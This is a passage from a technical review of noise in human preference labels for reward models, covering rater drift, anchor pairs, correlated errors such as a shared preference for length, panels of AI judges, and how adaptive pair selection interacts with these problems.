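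Labeling speed was a poor warning sign. The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to less than 9, but they sped up most while agreement was still stable.

### Anchor pairs

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project provides evidence about actual preferences. Melo and colleagues later used its raters' comparisons of Reddit summaries to test BAL-PM. The OpenAI team was concerned that raters' criteria might shift as new people joined and existing raters gained experience, so in most batches they included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. They tracked how often raters preferred each, and the rate stayed relatively constant, within noise.

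An anchor pair is a fixed pair that raters see repeatedly during collection. OpenAI used a looser version that fixed the two sources of the summaries but let the texts vary. This made raters less likely to remember their earlier answers, but the difficulty of the comparisons could vary from batch to batch.

The result may not apply to anonymous crowd workers, because OpenAI's team trained its raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements with them and dismissed the weakest performers. An overall rate can also stay constant while individual raters' judgments change in opposite directions.

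The anchor pairs determine which changes a developer can detect. In the table above, the clear pair reveals lower reliability but not the new criteria, while the trade-off pair responds to both. A tied pair can't reveal lower reliability, because a careful rater and a careless one both split their choices evenly. The best pairs for tracking reliability have a gap of about 2.4, where halving a rater's reliability lowers their accuracy from 92% to 77%. A good set of anchors therefore includes some fairly clear pairs and some that put important criteria in conflict.

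Small changes take many answers to detect. A developer needs about 1,500 anchor answers in each of the two batches to have an 80% chance of detecting that a preference rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 73% to 27% takes only about 15 per batch.

### Drift and plain inconsistency

A rater can give contradictory answers without drifting. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a constant gap of 1, a rater who judges the same pair twice gives the same answer only 61% of the time. With drift, answers given further apart in time disagree more often. If the rater's criteria change between the two answers, as in the trade-off pair, agreement falls to 39%.

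The same test works for ratings. Suppose the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average squared difference between two ratings of the same output is 200, whether they are an hour or a month apart. If the rater's offset also takes a random step each day with a variance of 20, the average rises to 220 after one day and 400 after ten.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect any stable preference. They looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets: PRISM, where people rated AI answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

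| Dataset | Pairs of similar prompts | Inconsistent pairs | Median rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main analysis | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PRISM, robustness check | 43,933 | 54.9% | – |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates come from the same paper and use the same similarity threshold, but the paper doesn't reconcile them. Neither rate measures drift, because the researchers didn't test whether the differences grew with time. Both datasets also contain ratings, so a change in a rater's offset over time could account for some of the inconsistency, and comparisons would cancel that offset.

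The strictest cases in PRISM are 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored an identical answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who had no real preference, and another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, someone who rated a neutral answer about Kanye West at 87 and then 54 may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. But these labels depend on the researchers' view of which preferences are plausible. The 44 cases also don't show how often people rate the same answer consistently, because the researchers selected only pairs with large differences.

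### When similar prompts deserve different scores

Different ratings of similar prompts are inconsistent only if the prompts, and any answers to them, deserve the same score, and often they don't. In the main PRISM analysis, only 65 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had the same prompt and the same answer. In the other 71, the person may have liked one answer better.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts but considered only three of them equivalent. In one of the other pairs, both prompts ask about a school's student records, but one asks only how the school records grades and the other asks about personal details, including names. Their average harm ratings were 28 and 51, a sensible difference.

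For the four pairs that weren't equivalent, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was more harmful. In 106 cases, a person rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. The headline inconsistency rate of 35.7% still includes these cases, which make up 44% of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent.

The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test of consistency. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Some of these differences may not be random. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems had average ratings of 80 and 65, so people as a group seem to have reacted to the wording. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, but 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, which looks more like individual inconsistency.

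For the paper's best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings by the variance expected for random sets of prompts rated by the same person. They report that removing people with high ratios reverses the majority's verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts.

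This ratio penalises people for telling mild prompts from severe ones. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from harmless to dangerous. A person who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a high variance, while one who rates them all 90 has none and looks perfectly consistent. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so the filter may select strict raters rather than reliable ones. If the two halves are equal in size, keeping only the more consistent half raises the average rating by about 6.6 points.

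The researchers simulated votes by five raters per prompt. Seventeen verdicts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. They leave open whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model. In OpenAI's summarisation project, leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help.

Repeating identical questions is a better test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. If a rater's true consistency is 80%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so 20 repeats would identify only the most erratic raters. The developer should also vary the interval between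 repeats, from minutes to weeks, to detect drift.

### What a fixed reliability gets wrong

Suppose a rater's accuracy falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 over 1,000 comparisons, and a static model assumes the average, 0.75, throughout. Bonald and Combes (2018) prove in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* that the vote described earlier, which weights each answer by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, is the best possible rule when the accuracies are known and raters make mistakes independently.

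| Stage | True accuracy | Correct weight | Weight in the static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Halfway | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Last answers | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The static model gives the first answers half the correct weight and the last answers 2.7 times the correct weight. If the rater picks A at the start and B at the end for the same pair, the two answers cancel out in the model, although the correct probability that A is better is 0.86.

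The static model makes avoidable mistakes when raters disagree, even though its estimate of our rater's average accuracy is exactly right. Early in the project, if a colleague with 80% accuracy disagrees with our rater, the model accepts the colleague's answer, although our rater is right in 69% of such cases. Near the end, if a colleague with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model accepts our rater's answer, which is now right in only 39% of cases.

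### Windows, forgetting factors and state-space models

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which estimates accuracy from the last W answers only. A long window includes many outdated answers, so the estimate lags behind the truth. A short one contains few answers, so the estimate has a high variance. If accuracy changes by δ per answer, the two errors are:

- Lag error: δ(W − 1)/2
- Random error: √(p(1 − p)/W), where p is the current accuracy

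In the example, δ is 0.0003. Halfway through, when the true accuracy is 0.75, the errors are:

| Window | Lag error | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 0.007 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| 160 answers | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 500 answers | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.077 |

A window of about 160 answers is best for this rater. It would be too long for a sudden lapse like those in CIFAR-10H, and unnecessarily short for someone whose accuracy hardly changes. These figures assume that the developer can check every answer. If only one answer in ten is to a gold question, the best window shrinks to about 35 checked answers and the combined error roughly doubles, to 0.09.

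A forgetting factor, λ, reduces the influence of old answers gradually:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest result

The latest result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Once the estimate has settled, a λ of 0.988 gives the same lag and random error as a window of 160 answers, but the developer stores only one number per rater.

Developers can also track reliability without gold questions if several people answer each question. Two independent raters with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of comparisons, while two with 60% accuracy agree on only 52%. Bonald and Combes estimate each rater's error rate from a running average of such agreement. In their basic algorithm, task number t has a weight of 1/t in the average, so after 1,000 tasks a new one counts for just 0.1% and recent drift has little effect on the estimate. A constant weight would give the average a forgetting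 factor. They also propose a version of the algorithm for error rates that change over time. But most preference datasets have only one answer per pair, so the developer would have to pay for additional answers to some pairs.

A state-space model treats reliability as a hidden quantity that changes a little between answers:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + random step with variance q

P(answer t is correct) = σ(aₜ)

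Here a is the log-odds of a correct answer, and also the weight the rater's vote should get. In the example, it falls from 2.20 to 0.41. Setting q to 0.003 allows a typical change of about 1.7 over 1,000 answers, close to the actual fall. A filter like the one in PreferenceEKF can then update the estimate of a after each answer. A larger q makes the estimate depend more on recent answers, as a shorter window would.

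This model tracks the uncertainty of its estimate, which a fixed window does not. Estimates for new raters change quickly because they start with high variance, and the developer can add variance after a rater takes a long break. The model can also include the number of answers since the rater's last rest, to represent fatigue that builds up during work and resets after a rest.

When comparisons differ in difficulty, the developer can use the logarithm of the rater's multiplier β as the hidden quantity, and estimate the scores and the changing multipliers together. Anchor pairs help because, without them, the developer can't distinguish a fall in every rater's reliability from a run of harder questions.

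Knowing how raters' accuracy usually changes can matter more than tracking each rater. Mou and colleagues trained an image classifier that could either label a picture or pass it to a simulated person, whose accuracy changed over time to match the record of one of three CIFAR-10H workers. A version with a recurrent neural network that received the person's most recently observed result was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time. Without any results from the person, the gain was still 0.9 to 3.0 points. However, the simulated people's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing, and a developer rarely knows a new rater's curve in advance.

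Lag matters most while collection is still under way. After collection ends, and before training the final reward model, the developer can estimate a rater's reliability at any point from the answers before and after it. If accuracy falls steadily, a window centred on that point has no lag error, because the more accurate earlier answers balance the less accurate later ones. Near the start and end of a rater's work, answers are available on only one side, so the estimates are less accurate.

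## Errors that raters share

Ten raters who tend to make the same mistakes provide less evidence than ten independent raters, and sometimes hardly more than one. Better estimates of each rater's reliability don't solve the problem, because careful and consistent raters can share a mistake too.

### How many independent raters a group is worth

Suppose n raters judge the same output, each with an error of variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

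σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent raters would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this m is the effective number of raters. The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same cluster, such as a neighbourhood, tend to give similar answers.

| Correlation ρ | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
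| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | None |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If raters' errors have correlation ρ, each error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a personal part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging more raters shrinks the personal part but not the shared part, so the variance of the average error never falls below ρσ², and no number of raters is more informative than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and the limit is 5. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) derives a similar floor for people who have to judge other people's perspectives and assume that those like themselves think as they do.

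The formula assumes that every pair of raters has the same correlation, but raters often work in separate teams. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team and none between teams. These raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Ten teams of 100 would be equivalent to about 92, so recruiting from more places can help more than enlarging a team.

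Shared errors also affect how a developer should spread labels over pairs. If ρ is 0.2, ten answers on each of 100 pairs are worth about 357 independent answers. One answer on each of 1,000 pairs is worth 1,000, if errors on different pairs are unrelated. But a developer with one answer per pair can't measure ρ, and using more pairs doesn't protect against an error that recurs on all of them, such as a preference for long responses.

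### Correlation reduces precision, and bias moves the average

Suppose output A is better than output B by 0.5, but B is longer and every rater gives the longer output an extra point. Each rater then judges as if A were worse by 0.5 and picks it only 38% of the time. Apart from this shared preference, the raters' errors are independent. For this pair, ρ is therefore zero and a hundred raters count as a hundred independent raters, but their majority is almost certain to be wrong.

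The table compares this case with two in which raters have no bias. In the middle column, shared misreadings make some pairs easier than others, so the chance of picking the better output varies around 62% according to a beta distribution. The answers have a correlation of 0.2.

| Raters | Majority correct: independent, no bias | Majority correct: correlated, no bias | Majority correct: independent, common bias |
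|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 65% | 32% |
| 11 | 80% | 69% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71% | 0% |

Correlated errors limit how much adding raters can improve the majority vote. If raters share a bias toward the worse option that outweighs the true gap between the options, each added rater makes the vote less accurate.

A shared bias can make raters' errors look correlated when a dataset mixes different kinds of pair. Suppose the better output is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, and every gap is 0.5. Raters with the same length preference are wrong on 18% of pairs in the first half and 62% in the second. A developer who ignores length will find that raters tend to be wrong on the same pairs, with an error correlation of 0.20, but within each half the correlation is zero. If the worse output were longer in every pair, the correlation would be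 zero across the whole dataset, even though 62% of answers would be wrong.

Even a small bias can matter after training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case in which 20% of answers come from raters whose working conditions raise their chance of choosing one kind of output by 15 percentage points. The average chance of choosing that output rises from 50% to 53%, whatever the correlation between raters. A reward model that fits this average gives the favoured output a reward 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning then multiplies that output's odds by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

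### Length, agreement and confidence

Much of the evidence that raters share a bias concerns length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising US attorneys to compare legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers kept the best document in each pair and generated a longer version of the weaker one. Twelve of the attorneys judged 300 of the new pairs and chose the best document 43.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the original pairs.

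The team separated the two influences with a simple model. If quality adds Q to an even split, and length adds L before the change and subtracts L after it, then:

- 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else. But some of the 13.3 points may reflect real quality, because a longer analysis can contain more useful detail, and generating a new document may have changed more than its length. The confidence interval for the fall is also wide, from 11 to 41 points. Still, the result gives little reason to expect hiring experts to remove a preference for length.

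Length also influenced ratings of spoken answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people rated audio responses, and the estimated effect of length was 3.5 points, or 3.3 points after adjusting for how good the audio sounded.

People also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic system more. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated an objective persona as less respectful than an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic ones.

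More agreement doesn't always raise ratings, however. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones, but fell for sycophantic replies.

Many of these participants were judging replies to themselves, whereas a paid rater usually judges replies to someone else. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite closer evidence, an analysis of existing human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. A rater's preference for answers that match their own opinion, by contrast, produces a shared error only among raters who hold that opinion, and the errors of raters with opposite opinions partly cancel out.

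The tone of an answer may have a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is about people's tendency to trust answers that sound certain. A rater who doesn't check the facts could both rely too much on such an answer and prefer it in a comparison, though these are different mistakes.

### Unclear instructions and partly correct answers

Vague instructions cause disagreement as well as shared error. Ghafouri and colleagues warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters can interpret "helpful" or "harmless" differently even when they have the same values. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers classified texts from published studies and disagreed more on the ambiguous texts. Some of the raters' errors cancel when their interpretations vary around the intended one, but not when the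 wording leads nearly everyone to the same unintended interpretation.

Raters can also make the same errors because they use the same precise scoring guide. The JudgmentBench attorneys scored documents with checklists written by legal experts. Attorneys who scored the same document agreed moderately, at 0.442. But the average scores for each task only weakly matched the intended order of the three quality levels, with a mean rank correlation of 0.15. Comparisons achieved a correlation of 0.91, though the link between quality and length probably raised it. Yang and colleagues note that if a checklist omits relevant aspects of quality, its users share the resulting error, and collecting more scores alone can't correct it. The intended order may also be imperfect, since the researchers created it by giving the model different prompts.

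Raters may also apply a clear rule more loosely than the developer intended. In summarisation research, a summary counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow this rule, using four datasets with a single human verdict for each summary. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the team combined their judgments in two ways. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, as the rule requires. The mean is the share of supported sentences, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0.67.

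The human verdicts correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five models in two datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. With Qwen3-32B, the most accurate model, the correlations in the largest dataset were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. In two other datasets, the difference was only 0.01 or 0.02. The team calls this tendency averaging bias.

Errors by the language models could have produced this pattern, because one wrong judgment changes the minimum more than the mean. The researchers therefore had an annotator check 492 sentences, and every model's error rate was low enough for their test to remain valid. They also reviewed summaries that people had approved even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence. The annotator confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unsupported.

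The study can't show why people approved these summaries. Raters who meant to follow the strict rule but overlooked some errors could produce a similar pattern, since they would be more likely to notice at least one error when a summary contained several. The study also doesn't measure correlation between raters. Under either explanation, though, a long answer with nine correct sentences and one that names the wrong president of South Africa could win approval from many raters, and collecting more votes wouldn't expose the error.

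### Working conditions

Raters at the same company may share deadlines, pay rates, supervisors and upsetting material. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages people to judge by superficial features. If one deadline affects a whole team, its members may all start to rely on length or tone in the same week. The Setswana students agreed more when they worked at the same time, which may be a sign of this.

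Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more specific mechanism, rater state bias, in which raters under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The stress could come from distressing prompts in the preference task, or from content moderation that the same workers do at other times. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderation and safety labelling, not preference comparisons.

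Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. An auditor with dated labels and rater identities would look for preferences that shift during a session, after distressing prompts, or among several raters at once. Preferences that stayed stable after controlling for the topic, the AI model and changes in the instructions would count against the hypothesis. The most direct test is to check whether raters favour validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows, but only the companies have the data for it. Outsiders can examine the replies of finished AI systems, but a developer may have made those replies warm on purpose.

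The paper states that nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters' errors, and its values of 0.1 and 0.2 are only illustrations. Ordinary agreement rates, such as the 72.6% among InstructGPT raters, don't measure this correlation because they count cases where both raters are right as well as cases where both are wrong. To estimate it, a developer needs judgments from several identified raters on the same pairs and an independent way to establish which output is better.

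### Raters who consult the same AI system

Raters who separately ask the same chatbot for advice can make the same mistakes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of workers on the recruitment site Prolific reported using them for open-ended questions. Both figures are about writing, and raters who only have to click on the better output may use AI less often.

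To measure what happens when workers see the same suggestions, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 crowd workers to identify themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and some groups saw AI-suggested labels. The results below are for 200 excerpts from New York with suggestions from GPT-4, and the ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions.

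| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five workers | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five workers | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five workers | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. The majority of workers found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels hadn't changed.

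Ordinary quality checks would not have detected the problem, because error rates on test questions did not differ significantly between workers who saw suggestions and those who didn't. About 11.6% of answers to these questions were wrong overall. Workers reported more confidence when they had suggestions, but they were no faster. They labeled themes rather than comparing outputs, and everyone in a group saw the same suggestions by design. The effect on a preference dataset would depend on how many raters consult an AI system and whether they use the same one.

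### Nine AI judges and about two independent votes

AI judges provide the clearest measurements of correlated error, because researchers can ask every judge about every item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to classify the relationship between two sentences in each of 1,000 items. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

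9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth no more than 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. For independent judges with the same accuracy, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better output, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

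We can't apply these figures to human raters, because the correlation depends on the judges and the task. Language models may have learned from much of the same text. People's experiences vary more, but a team of raters may share instructions and habits that the models didn't share.

Kohli also gives an effective number for ten human labels, between 4.0 and 5.8, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. This figure is based on ten answers drawn at random from the pooled human answers to each item. The method treats people as interchangeable, so it can't be used to tell whether colleagues make the same mistakes. The human majority also defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

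A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be right nearly all the time if each judge is accurate. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used 21 AI judges, made from seven models and three prompts, to check product descriptions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent judges, yet the majority matched the final labels 95% of the time. That figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers accepted 89% of the labels without expert review when the majority agreed with the original label. But in a separate check of 100 unanimous verdicts, an expert overturned none.

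### Models that allow for shared errors

Dawid-Skene assumes that raters err independently, so shared errors can inflate its estimates of their reliability. One alternative adds a term for each pair of raters who agree more often than their accuracies would predict. Another adds a hidden factor, such as a taste for long answers, that influences several raters at once. *JABER* (2026) describes an example of each for AI judges, Ising-based aggregation and CARE respectively.

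The first approach needs a lot of overlap. A team of 40 raters has 780 correlations to estimate, and if two raters have 100 pairs in common, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.1. A latent-group model reduces the number of unknowns by placing each rater in one of a few hidden groups with similar tastes. For group g, the Bradley-Terry formula might become

P(rater prefers A) = σ(gap + b_g × length difference),

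where b_g is the group's taste for length. If the groups answer pairs with different combinations of quality and length, the developer can estimate how much their tastes differ.

The answers still can't reveal a taste that all the groups share, because adding 0.5 to every b_g and subtracting 0.5 × the length difference from every gap leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The developer could fix the average taste at zero, but that would count the shared bias as genuine quality. They need outside evidence to measure the shared bias, such as known scores or pairs in which they have added length without adding anything useful.

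*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) works out how many yes-or-no ratings per item a model needs when ratings of the same item are correlated. Their model uses one correlation for all items and estimates how often raters accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

| What the developer knows | Ratings needed per item |
|---|---|
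| The ratings are independent | 3 |
| The ratings have a known correlation | 3 |
| The ratings have an unknown correlation | 5 |
| The true labels of some items | 2 |

Five ratings are enough for almost all possible parameter values, while four sometimes leave two explanations that fit equally well. The first three rows also require that raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If some true labels are available, the model can work even when the raters are systematically wrong, provided the labelled items are a suitable random sample. A typical preference dataset has one answer per pair, which is too few for any row of the table. A developer would need repeated answers on at least some pairs, or a model that connects different pairs through their features.

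Zhang and Martinez tested the method on repeated judgments by seven language models. On the more balanced of two test sets, ten ratings by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed independence gave 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers, but none of the 42 contained the rate calculated from human labels. Allowing for correlation raised coverage to 90% on the balanced set. The test used repeated ratings from one judge at a time, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle ratings from a team of people.

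Other corrections for labelling errors fail if raters share a preference. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) assumes that human coders err independently and that a text influences their answers only through its true label. If two texts have the same true label but coders favour the longer one, the second assumption is false.

Knowing how raters' errors are correlated helps only modestly. Suppose three raters are equally accurate, two have errors with a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent. With equal weights, the group is equivalent to 1.96 independent raters. The best weights, 26% for each of the first two and 47% for the third, raise this to 2.11. In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by accuracy or using Dawid-Skene recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlation. Weights based on the correlations recovered 21% on one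 dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

In the earlier example with an extra point for length, two raters agree 53% of the time, the same as two unbiased raters. With 3 extra points instead of 1, they would agree 86% of the time, but each would pick the worse output 92% of the time. A strong enough bias therefore increases agreement while lowering accuracy.

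Pooling many answers can make a shared bias look more convincing. The JudgmentBench attorneys chose the better document in only 66.9% of individual comparisons, but the pooled ranking correlated at 0.91 with the intended order. Pooling would likewise turn a modest shared preference for length into an almost perfect ranking by length. Yang and colleagues point out that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface features that are only loosely related to quality.

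Raters can also agree closely with a trusted group and still share a bias that distorts a particular comparison. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared texts that language models wrote from true data with texts they wrote from false data. One AI judge's scores were within one point of the human annotators' scores 80.9% of the time. But this judge estimated that false data lowered faithfulness by 0.177 points, while another estimated 0.049 points for the same texts. Compared with human labels, the judges slightly favored texts based on true data, and this bias was several times larger than the 0.049-point estimate.

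## Adaptive selection with drifting and correlated raters

With random selection, a wrong answer only adds a wrong label, but with adaptive selection it also changes which questions come next. The usual selection rules assume that raters' noise is independent and constant. When raters share a bias or change over time, these rules can use much of the labeling budget on pairs that raters judge badly.

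### Where a shared bias decides the answer

Suppose every rater adds 0.5 points to the longer output, whatever its quality. The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. The Bradley-Terry model gives these chances that a rater picks the better output:

| True gap | No bias | The better output is shorter | The better output is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 92% |

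When the shorter output is better by 0.2, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority is right 31% of the time with 11 raters and 7% of the time with 101. When the shorter output is better by 2, a majority of 11 raters is right 99% of the time.

A rule that picks near-ties selects pairs with a predicted probability close to 50%. Once the reward model has learned to predict raters who favor longer outputs, these pairs are no longer true ties. In most of them, the shorter output is better by about 0.5, just enough to cancel the bonus for length. If the outputs' true quality scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length, the bias reverses the order of 14% of random pairs, about half of the 10% of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, and none of the 10% with the largest.

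Each reversal is a small error, because the true gap is always below 0.5. But the developer is paying for answers that are nearly random, and can't tell from an even split whether two outputs are equally good or a bias has cancelled a real difference.

Asking about clear pairs makes the labels more accurate but doesn't keep the bias out of the reward model. With a gap of 2, raters choose the better output 82% of the time when it is shorter and 92% when it is longer. Given enough of these labels, the model will still learn that length is worth half a point.

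The choice of pairs has a larger effect if raters use length only to break near-ties. Suppose they add 0.5 to the longer output's score when the gap is 0.2 but ignore length when the gap is 2. A reward model trained only on the close pairs would learn a length bonus of 0.5, and one trained only on the clear pairs would learn a bonus of 0. With equal numbers of both, and the rest of the model held fixed, the bonus would be about 0.35.

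Pukdee and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Bradley-Terry training minimises an average mismatch in which each pair is weighted by how often the developer asks about it. This weighting doesn't affect what the model eventually learns if the model can match every probability, but otherwise it helps determine which errors remain. Two developers with the same raters and outputs but different selection rules could therefore end up with different reward models, however many labels they bought.

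### Harder questions that look like tired raters

Adaptive selection often starts with fairly clear pairs and moves to closer ones as the estimates improve. Raters then make more mistakes even if they are as careful as before. When the typical gap falls from 2 to 0.5, a rater's chance of picking the better output falls from 88% to 62%, and two independent raters agree on 53% of pairs instead of 79%.

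A developer who tracks only accuracy or agreement would see what looks like severe fatigue. If they also assumed that the gap was still 2, they would infer that the raters' multiplier β had fallen from 1 to 0.25. They might then dismiss good raters or give their latest answers too little weight.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If fatigue halves the raters' reliability, a true gap of 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 1 did before. More pairs then look close, so a rule that selects near-ties sends more of them to the tired raters.

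Erskine and colleagues used simulated trainers to test a method that estimates trainers' reliability and selects uncertain actions. Their model gives each trainer one probability of being right, regardless of how hard the question is. With human trainers, selecting difficult questions could lower these estimates even if nobody's reliability had changed.

A change in criteria does a different kind of harm, because it mixes two standards in one dataset. In the earlier trade-off pair, output A is more accurate and B is more detailed. Raters choose A 73% of the time at first and 27% after they start to value detail more. If a selection rule stops asking about this pair while A is ahead, the dataset keeps the old standard for it and applies the new one to pairs that are still open. Random selection also mixes the standards, but the mixture doesn't depend on how quickly each pair was settled.

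Anchor pairs can distinguish these explanations because their difficulty stays fixed. If accuracy falls on the adaptively chosen pairs but not on the anchors, the questions have probably become harder. If it falls on both, the raters have probably changed. The developer needs to place anchors at random points among the other questions, since anchors shown only at the start of a session would not detect fatigue at the end.

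### Random pairs, near-ties, large gaps and ratings

No way of asking is best under every kind of noise:

| Questions | Independent mistakes | Falling reliability | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Average out, though clear pairs use up some labels | Easy to detect, because average difficulty stays the same | Reverses some pairs |
| Near-ties | Average out slowly in each pair | Hard to distinguish from harder questions | Reverses the most pairs |
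| Large gaps | Rarely change the order | Makes the gap look smaller | Seldom changes the order, but the model can still learn the bias |
| Ratings | Average out | Makes each rating less precise | Stays in every rating |

Careless mistakes don't favour one kind of output, so selection methods can allow for them. *Hybrid-MST* (2018), which chooses pairs in batches, includes protection against raters who answer at random or report the opposite of their preference. A preference for longer outputs is harder to allow for because careful raters can have it too.

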